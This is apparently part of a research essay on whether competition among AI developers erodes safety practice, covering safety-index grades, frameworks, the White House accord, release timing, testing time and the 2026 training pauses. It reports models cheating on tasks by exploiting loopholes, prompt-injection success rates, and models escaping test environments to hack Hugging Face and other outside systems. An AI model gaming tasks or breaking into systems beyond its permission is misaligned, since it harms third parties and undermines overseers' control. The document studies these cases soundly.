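The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark leads. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to June 3, 2026. On a scale where a C is worth 2.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. xAI scored 0.65, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

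Besides documents, this index covers evidence such as test results and reported accidents. But the institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are true. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own outlook. For instance, companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

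| Developer | White House study (end of 2024) | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index grade, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | C+ to C |
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | C+ to C+ |
| Google | 77% | −6 | C to C |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D to D+ |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Not scored in 2024 | D to F |

In tests of the models themselves, a developer's rank on one kind of safety is a poor guide to its rank on another, at least when the comparison involves different models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the startup Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 51% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 63% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the hardest to manipulate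 with hidden instructions. These attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94% for a model from the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Similar rivals, different grades

Anthropic and xAI buy similar chips, recruit similar researchers and sell similar products, yet they received very different grades. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, identical labs all devote the same share of their computing power to research. Large differences between real companies are evidence against using such a model to predict that all developers will behave alike.

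Differences between developers count much less against an incentive model's comparative statics, which are its predictions about how behavior changes with competition. Suppose one developer normally tests a new AI system for ten weeks and another for two. If a rival catches up and both halve their testing, an incentive model that predicted cuts was right about the direction of change, even though it wrongly treated the two companies as identical. Checking this requires following the same companies as competition changes, because a single set of scores cannot show how their behavior changed.

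In the AI Safety Index, Meta's grade rose slightly between winter 2025 and summer 2026, while those of OpenAI and xAI fell. If growing competition were the main influence on all three developers, their grades would probably have moved in the same direction. However, xAI did not answer the index's survey in summer 2026, for the first time, so its lower grade may partly reflect missing information. The grading panel also had a new member. Because the changes are small and the grades average the opinions of only a few people, they only weakly suggest that something other than shared competition matters.

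Companies may face different incentives because they have different customers. The three most transparent companies in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than the public does. This explanation keeps the assumption that firms act in their own interest and drops only the assumption that they are identical. If it is correct, a developer that moves from selling to consumers to selling to businesses should become more transparent.

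Wan and colleagues instead attribute the variation mainly to how much priority each company gives transparency, and less to "systemic pressures". But they also notice that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored finished in the exact middle, and suggest that these companies share an incentive to avoid the bottom but have little reason to reach the top. Both explanations may be partly true, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the scores. The next edition could test the second explanation, because if it is right, the five should finish in the middle again even if the questions change.

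There is also some evidence about whether users reward safety information. For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and run these models. Nearly all had a model card, a document that describes the model, and the researchers counted the safety-related keywords in each card.

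A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts. Its developer predicted them much better. Cards for Meta and Google models tended to have many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to have few. The texts of the cards also clustered by developer.

If downloaders cared about safety information, popular models should have more of it, so the finding counts against the idea that customers will drive a race to the top. But boilerplate can raise a keyword count, and a company that reuses one template for 20 models has made only one decision. Downloads also measure what users want and are a poor measure of the pressure from rivals. And the result covers only models that people can download for free, whose users may care less about safety information than a bank that pays for a service.

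### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024, and Meta and xAI introduced theirs in 2025. This looks like a race to the top, since Anthropic's main rivals adopted its practice within two years.

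But governments were also encouraging developers to adopt safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to develop such frameworks. Seven of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index were among them. By June 2026, five of the seven had a framework, but Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, had none. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, also had none.

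This evidence at least includes a comparison with companies that made no promise, but the sample is very small. If five of the nine companies had been chosen at random to have frameworks, there would have been a one in six chance that neither non-signatory had one. Anthropic and OpenAI also had their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there can't have caused them.

Legal pressure is a third explanation. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Copying, a public pledge and legal pressure would each lead to more frameworks in these years, so counting frameworks can't show which mattered most.

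According to the index's reviewers, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI's names nobody with the authority to make decisions. One reviewer calls xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". On this evidence, Anthropic's idea of publishing a policy spread further than its idea of giving someone the power to stop a release, which could cost a company much more. Anthropic's own framework is more detailed than the others, but the reviewers also found no independent audit.

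A more recent case may be better evidence of copying. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI, so the copying doesn't have to be inferred from the dates. By November, the blogger Zvi was writing in *AI #195* about OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". The word "somewhat" suggests that OpenAI's version may be weaker than Anthropic's, and how much it burdens OpenAI will depend on what the evaluators can see and say.

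### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

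The reasoning behind the clause is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, a second model with the same capability may add little danger. This is a serious argument, but it could come from a company that cared only about safety or from one that wanted an excuse to keep up with rivals. OpenAI's motive can't be inferred from the clause alone, but the clause's conditions make a future breach easier to spot. If OpenAI quietly weakened a requirement after a rival's release, it would break the revised promise as well as the original one.

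Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards had not kept up with its models, whatever its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute calls the new position a "competitor-contingent" consideration of a pause, and one of its reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

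The usual defence of such a change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. This holds only if a less careful rival is close behind and would not slow down in response. In Gan's model, when one of the three labs slows down, the other two slow down a little. Nobody has tested that prediction either, so companies that rely on this defence and critics who reject it are both guessing how rivals would react.

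In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a larger lead makes the leader more careful. The reported wording fits that model better than Fudenberg and Koh's September model, which predicts nearly the reverse. The wording also suggests a test, because Anthropic would have much less excuse under its own policy for continuing if it gained a clear lead while its safeguards were inadequate.

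The index's reviewers also say that Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta backslid on its own commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to mean that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

All this agrees with the prediction that companies will loosen expensive promises. It is harder to establish whether rivals caused the loosening. OpenAI revised its framework in the month it released o4-mini, and Anthropic's new version took effect in the month it released Claude Opus 4.6. This timing is weak evidence that the releases and revisions were linked, because Anthropic brought out a major model every two or three months around that time, so almost any date would have fallen within about six weeks of one. To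 test for pressure from rivals, someone would have to measure each company's lead over several years and check whether revisions cluster when leads shrink. Even then, four developers that each loosened a pledge once or twice are too few for a firm answer.

Experience could also explain the revisions. A company that wrote a policy in 2023, when nobody had used one, may have found some of its rules unworkable. If companies were learning from experience, we would expect some rules to become stricter and others looser. Google DeepMind, for example, did extend its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company. But the pause pledges, which could burden companies most, all moved toward fewer obligations, and learning alone doesn't explain that very well.

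Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military use and sought defence partnerships, which xAI and Mistral were already seeking. Here the attraction of a large new customer may have mattered as much as competition did.

Anthropic also provides a counterexample. It refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A company that kept its promises only when doing so was easy would have accepted the demand. A defender of the incentive model could say that the refusal pleased employees and other customers, but they would need evidence that this benefit was worth at least as much as the contract.

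By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, each proposal depends on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and no company promised to stop first. Firms in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both would rather pace but each expects the other to race, would make such statements. So would a company that wanted to look responsible and was confident that the conditions would never be met. Even a weaker written commitment doesn't settle what a company will do, since some developers paused parts of their work later that year.

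### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a summer in which models had broken into outside companies' systems during testing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

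1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
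4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies will also meet to develop common standards. They say they are committed to these steps whether or not anyone requires them, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology.

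The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements and is meant to carry moral force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Wang and colleagues asked for precise commitments that suit each company and that the public can check. The accord is more precise than the 2023 text in one respect, because an outsider can check whether a board committee exists. But it doesn't define "robust" controls, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. The same four layers apply to OpenAI and to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The auditors report to the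 board, and the four layers don't require companies to publish those reports.

In August, the White House talked to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others about a voluntary framework for evaluating new models, then declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether companies comply. According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling".

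Researchers have a record of what most of the accord's signatories were doing shortly before they signed, a kind of record that Wang and colleagues lacked. Besides the gaps at Anthropic and Meta, reviewers for the summer 2026 index found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and no advisory, audit or oversight body in xAI's framework. Nvidia was not in the index, so researchers would need a separate baseline for it.

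If companies keep their easiest promises first, they should have named their internal teams and board committees within a year or so. They should be slower to hire auditors with full access, and slower still to let an auditor's finding delay a release. This prediction will have failed if several companies publish critical audits and hold back products because of them.

Even then, the accord might not be the cause. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of frontier models, takes effect in January 2027, and California already has a similar law. Anyone scoring the accord should therefore give more weight to steps included only in the accord than to steps these laws require.

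## Release dates and time spent on safety testing

Developers rarely rewrite their safety policies, but they release models every few weeks, and each release has a public date. If competition drives a developer's conduct, the developer would release its own model sooner when a rival releases one, and would spend less time on safety testing as rivals catch up.

Predictions about release dates and about testing time need separate evidence, because a company can launch a model ten days early without dropping any safety tests if the model was already finished and the company was holding it for a marketing event.

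### What a statistical test needs

A test needs a list of dated releases, and someone has to decide what belongs on it before looking for a pattern. OpenAI alone sells flagship models, cheaper versions and coding versions. An analyst who counts a minor update because it came out the day after a rival's launch biases the list towards showing a race. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) compiled a calendar of major releases from model cards, company blogs and developer announcements for their study of share prices, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They had no reason to favour dates that look like racing, so their calendar would be a good place to start.

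The test also needs a measure of safety effort, such as days of testing, staff hours or computing power. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that outsiders cannot observe how real developers divide their research budgets. They built a simulation in which six invented companies split a monthly budget between research, safety and product work. In one run, the companies' safety shares ranged from about 10% to 44%, and a critical incident cut the leader's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. These numbers come from the simulation's rules and the language models that played the companies, and Dave and colleagues write that the simulation "predicts no real market". Its companies also plan month by month, so it is little help in judging whether a real developer would move a launch by a few days.

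The hardest requirement to meet is an event that changes the competitive pressure on a developer for reasons unrelated to its own plans. Suppose OpenAI and Google tend to release models at around the same time. Each may be reacting to the other, but both may also have received new chips in the same quarter or want to launch before the December holidays. An analyst needs such an event to separate these explanations.

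The export controls of June 2026 provide an imperfect test. They took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and neither OpenAI nor Google had arranged this. The two companies might have tested their own models for longer because they faced less competition, or they might have hurried to release them to win over Anthropic's customers. An analyst would have to choose between these predictions before checking what the companies did. Nineteen days is also short compared with the time it takes to prepare a model, so a longer interruption would make a better test.

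### Two launches on February 5

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers now release so many models that some launches will fall on the same day by chance, so the shared date does not prove that the two companies were racing.

Suppose two developers each have ten notable releases a year, at random over 250 working days. Each release by one developer has a 10 in 250 chance of landing on a date the other has used, so the expected number of shared dates is 10 × 10/250 = 0.4 a year. The chance that all ten releases miss the other developer's dates is 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.67, so the chance of at least one shared date in any year is about 33%.

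These assumptions probably understate how often release dates coincide by chance. If both companies launched only on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, they would have 150 days to choose from, and the chance of a shared date would rise to about 50%. An observer would also have noticed a shared date between other developers, not just Anthropic and OpenAI. Five developers make ten pairs, so with ten releases each over 250 days they would share about four dates a year, and a year without any would be very unusual.

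One shared date is therefore almost no evidence of a reaction. A better test would use the full list of dates, for example by counting how many of OpenAI's releases came within seven days after one of Anthropic's. If Anthropic had ten releases a year and these seven-day windows did not overlap, they would cover 70 of 365 days, and about two of ten OpenAI releases would fall inside them by chance. Four or more would do so about 11% of the time, and five or more about 3% of the time. An analyst could then repeatedly shift all of one company's release dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the spacing between them, and count how often the shifted dates produce at least as many matches as the real ones.

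Even a clear excess would have two possible explanations. A company may rush out a model because a rival has just launched one, or it may hold back a finished model and launch it on the same day as a rival's to take some of the attention. Both are competitive behaviour, but holding a model back delays its release and gives testers more time, if the company lets them use it. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know what release date the company had planned before it heard about the rival's launch.

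### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. On December 1, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT quickly. According to press accounts, he put off other work, including plans for advertising, to do this. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3.

The dates alone are weak evidence, because a developer that makes ten releases a year at random times has about a 47% chance of releasing something within 23 days of any given date. The memo is stronger evidence because it shows the company changing its priorities under pressure before the release. Postponing advertising also postponed revenue, which counts against a model in which the company cares only about this year's profit, but fits one in which it fears permanently losing users to Google.

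A large model takes months to build, so a memo written ten days before the launch cannot be the reason OpenAI built GPT-5.2. At most, the memo moved the release date by days or weeks. OpenAI's internal schedule from mid-November would show how far the date moved, but not whether the company tested GPT-5.2 less than it had intended, because engineers could have saved the time on other tasks.

### From six months to a few days

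The best-known evidence on testing time is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the report said OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. All three articles repeat the same newspaper story, so they are not independent evidence.

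When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The framework is a policy document, so it is not evidence for or against the claim about how many days the testers had.

The story is useful because it concerns what OpenAI did, whereas scores for safety disclosure cover only what companies publish. The change is also in the direction the incentive models predict, since OpenAI faced much stronger competition in 2025 than when it was testing GPT-4. But the story compares one company at two dates, and much else changed in between.

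One change is the number of models a company tests. A company that tests ten models for three weeks each does 30 weeks of testing, slightly more than a company that tests one model for 26 weeks, though each model gets much less. Three weeks each may be enough if the ten models are small revisions of one another, but it may not be if they differ in what they can do.

Automation is another possible explanation for shorter tests, since a test that once took a team a month may now run overnight. The flaws users find after a release could help distinguish this explanation from competitive pressure. If automation accounts for the change, users should find no more serious flaws in the first weeks than they used to, but if OpenAI dropped useful tests to keep up with competitors, they should find more of the flaws that a longer test would have caught. Anyone making this comparison would have to define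 a serious flaw in advance and allow for growth in the number of users, because more users find more flaws.

Five days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had tested them beforehand. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools around the model. METR expected that more effort would have drawn out better performance. The Decoder reports that METR's evaluation of o3 lasted three weeks.

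METR's account does not show that testing time shrank, though it seems to confirm the newspaper story and many readers took it that way. Showing a reduction requires two durations measured in the same way, and METR gave only one. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* reproduces TechCrunch's later clarification that METR had not meant that it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. Three weeks may well be too short to find everything that matters. The time an outside evaluator gets could also shrink while the time a developer's own staff spend grows, or the reverse.

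The gap between a release and its safety report is much easier to measure. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, and dated their system card, which describes the models' safety tests, the same day (OpenAI, 2025). Two days earlier it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. An outsider could compile these gaps for every developer and check whether they widen when rivals are close. A late report may mean that a company launched before it had finished testing, or only that it had not finished writing the report. The gaps would still be useful, because companies cannot easily hide them.

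### Where such a test has worked

Economists have measured how racing to publish affects quality in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, start from a model of two scientists who may be working on the same protein. Each chooses how long to work before publishing. Working longer improves the result, with diminishing returns, but raises the risk that the other will publish first.

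Let *g* be the probability that a rival is working on the same problem. Suppose the rival may have started at any time up to Δ years earlier or later. The first to publish gets a share θ₁ of the project's value and the second gets θ₂, and both scientists discount the future at rate *r*. Under these assumptions, a scientist stops when the percentage improvement from a little more work falls to

*r* + (*g*/2Δ) × (θ₁ − θ₂)/*S*

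where *S* is the share that she can expect on average, (1 − *g*/2)·θ₁ + (*g*/2)·θ₂. Without a rival, *g* is zero and only her impatience matters.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the quality after *m* years is 1 − e^(−*m*), *r* is 5%, Δ is one year and θ₁ is 1.

| Situation | Years of work | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3.0 | 95% |
| A certain rival, and the second to publish gets 90% of the winner's share | 2.4 | 91% |
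| A certain rival, and the second to publish gets 50% of the winner's share | 1.3 | 72% |

The same rival does far more damage when there is more to lose by coming second. Hill and Stein add that valuable projects attract more scientists, so they expect work on the most important proteins to be the most rushed.

They tested this on 20,434 newly solved structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals and funders require scientists to deposit their results. They estimated how valuable a protein looked in advance by predicting its citations from facts known before anyone had solved it, such as its type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited nearly the same structure when the first team's became public. They estimated how long the scientists had worked on a structure from the time between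 taking the X-ray measurements and depositing it.

The quality measure combines three technical scores. The first measures how fine a detail the X-ray data can show. The second measures how well the proposed structure fits the tenth of the data that the scientist did not use to build it. The third counts the parts of the protein that bend at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three scores itself, and in 2014 it ran the same checks on its old structures, so scientists cannot improve their scores by describing their work more favourably.

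Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins may be harder to solve, but allowing for the size of the molecule barely changes the result. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2024) also looked at human proteins, which attract more competition but are slightly less complex on average than other proteins. The quality of their structures was still more than 0.2 standard deviations lower.

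A more convincing check uses scientists who had less reason to race. Some federally funded groups aim to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins for others to build on, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of work on important proteins, quality would fall as steeply with importance in these groups as elsewhere. It falls less steeply, which suggests that competition was part of the cause.

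The evidence on speed is weaker. When Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap is still about half a standard deviation, but the time difference shrinks to about six weeks and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Their measure also leaves out the time spent growing protein crystals, which is often the slowest step. To test the mechanism directly, they ran a survey experiment in several fields that randomly varied how much competition researchers believed they faced. Researchers who believed competition was strong said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

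Later scientists repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins' structures again, at an estimated cost of $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also fix a model after release, but cannot undo what people have already done with it.

### What coming first is worth

In Hill and Stein's model, the effect of a rival depends on the gap in rewards between first and second place. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) measured that gap in the same field. It found that winners get more attention, but that teams who lose a race are only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists therefore seem to rush for a prize well short of winner-take-all. This gives incentive models some support, because it suggests that haste does not require an enormous reward for speed.

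Share prices give some evidence about the rewards in AI. Borri and colleagues measured how closely each listed company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use, then examined share prices around releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over five days, the companies whose share prices moved most closely with AI use gained 1.7% relative to those whose prices moved least closely with it. After adjustment for common influences on share prices, the relative gain was 0.9% and only marginally significant. Releases by other developers had a smaller effect.

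Investors evidently think that frontier releases matter, but these gains are spread across the economy, with retailers among the more exposed companies. Borri and colleagues did not set out to measure the reward to the developer that made the release. The share prices also do not show whether any developer shortened a test, or what a developer loses by being second. An estimate of that loss would compare a company that launched first with a similar one that launched a month later.

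The study's customer data may be more useful. They come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models and handles roughly 2% of the world's AI use. The average account has used more than five models, and 70% have used at least two providers. Such customers can switch within minutes when a better model appears, so developers have a reason to respond quickly to rivals. But customers can switch again a month later, which makes any lead less valuable. OpenRouter's users are probably more technical than most, so big companies with long contracts may behave differently.

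### Aviation as a counterexample

In 2020 Will Hunt, a political scientist, examined how the aviation industry was adopting AI and whether competition was lowering its safety standards. Unlike the research above, his preliminary findings pointed to a "gentle race to the top" in safety, according to a summary by Gupta (2020). Hunt's report recommends trying AI where a failure is less dangerous, such as in planning routes or predicting when a part needs maintenance, before using it to control a flight.

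Aviation firms compete hard yet remain careful, which is evidence against the claim that competition alone makes companies careless. It is consistent with the argument of Askell and colleagues that regulation, liability and buyers can restrain a race. An aircraft maker needs approval from safety authorities, often in several countries, and Gupta notes that trade depends heavily on countries accepting each other's safety standards. A firm that lowered its standards could lose its export markets.

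Aviation firms may also be cautious because they cannot yet sell an AI pilot and so have little to race for. Some formal models predict caution when the prize is distant, and Hunt (2020) warned in *Fortune* that without better rules the benefits of AI in aviation and other safety-critical industries would remain "always a few years away". A study of one regulated industry at one time cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of a distant prize. Separating them would require a follow-up study once AI flight control is close to market, to see whether the standards still hold.

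Aviation has safety standards that are older than AI, so an observer can ask whether an airline's AI system meets the rules for the system it replaces. No earlier standard exists for a chatbot that can write computer viruses, which makes it hard for an outsider to say what would count as a developer lowering its safety standards.

### The missing data

Models of innovation races have been less useful because quality is hard to measure, according to the online law journal Jotwell's review of Hill and Stein's paper. Quality is still hard to measure in the case of AI developers, as a comparison with the protein data shows.

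| What Hill and Stein had | The nearest equivalent for AI developers |
|---|---|
| 20,434 comparable projects | Perhaps a few dozen major releases a year, of very different sizes |
| Two dates that show how long most teams worked | Release dates, and occasional remarks by outside evaluators |
| Quality scores that authors cannot manipulate, recalculated for old projects | None; developers mostly choose which tests to run and report |
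| Losing teams that remain visible in the archive | Abandoned and postponed models usually stay secret |
| Groups that do the same work with less reason to be first | None at the frontier |

The biggest problem is the lack of a score for the quality of safety testing. With one, a fairly small sample might be enough to compare releases made under heavy and light competition. If racing lowered the quality of testing by as much, relative to its normal variation, as it seems to lower the quality of protein structures, an analyst would need about 35 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Five developers making ten releases a year each could supply that many in under two years.

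A study that used only testing times would need far more data. In the protein data, the time saved on important projects is only about 0.12 standard deviations, because projects vary so much in length for other reasons. Detecting a difference of that relative size would take around 1,100 releases in each group. The effect on AI developers may be larger, and the calculation treats releases as independent, which they are not. Still, if a study of a few dozen testing times found no effect of competition, that would not show that there was none.

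Differences in capability also complicate the comparison, because safety frameworks require more tests for more dangerous models, and developers compete hardest over the most capable models. A simple comparison could therefore find longer tests where competition is strongest, even if every developer was testing less than it should. The analyst would have to compare models of similar capability, much as Hill and Stein allowed for the size of a protein.

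Developers could supply some of the missing data with little effort by stating in each system card when they finished the version they tested, when testing began and ended, and whether they released that same version. Outside evaluators could publish the dates of their own access in a common format, so that readers can compare the length of access across releases. Researchers could also repeat the survey experiment with professional model testers, asking some to plan the tests for a model whose nearest rival is a month behind and others to plan for a lead of a year. The answers would show only what testers say they would do, but the researchers would assign the size of the lead at random, which they can't do with real launch dates.

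## Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Developers usually announce their pauses, but outsiders seldom learn when a developer has shortened its safety tests. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that they had stopped some training or held back a model, with no agreement that rivals would do the same. The simplest race models do not easily explain these decisions, because in them a company that slows down alone falls behind while its rivals continue.

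The more a pause hurts a lab's chances against its rivals, the more it counts against these models. In Gan's main case, each lab already moves at the speed that suits it best, so a small change, such as a short pause, makes almost no difference to it. With the value that Gan gives to a head start, gaining or losing two weeks changes a lab's odds against a rival by about 4%, and six weeks by about 11%. A self-interested lab might well accept 4% worse odds to repair a security flaw, but it would need a much stronger reason to stop for six months while rivals caught up.

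### OpenAI's two weeks in August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models at that level, even during development.

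OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller runs continued, though OpenAI was still holding back some experimental ones on September 1.

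OpenAI also delayed Astra itself, which had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing the release of its own model because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covers the release on September 3, 27 days after the slowdown was announced and six days after the large run restarted. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the dates don't show that OpenAI rushed untested work into a product.

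OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave only one figure. Its expanded monitoring system, which checks what models do as they work, uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. Monitoring may well take up more computing power than the pause, since a two-week pause in one kind of training leaves the chips free for other jobs. If monitored work took up half of the company's computing power, a year of monitoring would use as much as the whole company does in about five weeks.

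Nearly any motive would lead a company to pause in some way after its models had broken into other firms. OpenAI's managers may have feared a catastrophe, lawsuits, new regulation, or the loss of customers who let its models into their own systems. They also had an ordinary security reason, since a model that escapes from a test could damage the company that built it. Astra may also not have been ready to sell, in which case OpenAI lost little by the delay. Only an internal calendar from July could show how much time OpenAI lost.

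The monitoring could help distinguish the other motives, because it keeps costing money after press coverage ends. A company worried mainly about customers could stop monitoring internal training runs, which customers never see, and monitor only its products. A company worried about liability would monitor both while courts and regulators were paying attention. If OpenAI kept monitoring its internal runs after the legal risk had faded and a rival had overtaken it, the best remaining explanation would be fear of what its models might do.

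In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. Two months later, it slowed down alone. A forecast based on its June statement would have wrongly predicted that it would wait for a government.

### Anthropic's halted tests

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident from its own tests on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company afterwards halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Most of this training had resumed by the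 end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual check. The outside tests have also resumed, under stricter rules.

Anthropic did not give exact dates for these pauses or estimate their cost. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, says the training pause "seems smaller in magnitude" than OpenAI's. News reports such as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relied on Anthropic's own post, so they do not independently confirm its account.

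Halting safety tests is an odd form of restraint, because the company learns less about how dangerous its models are. A halt slows a developer down only if the developer won't release a model until the tests are finished. If Anthropic had kept releasing models while outside testers waited, the halt would have saved it time. A company would have security and liability reasons to stop tests that had damaged strangers' systems. An outsider would need the dates of the halt and the testing dates of each model Anthropic released that autumn to tell whether the company also gave anything up.

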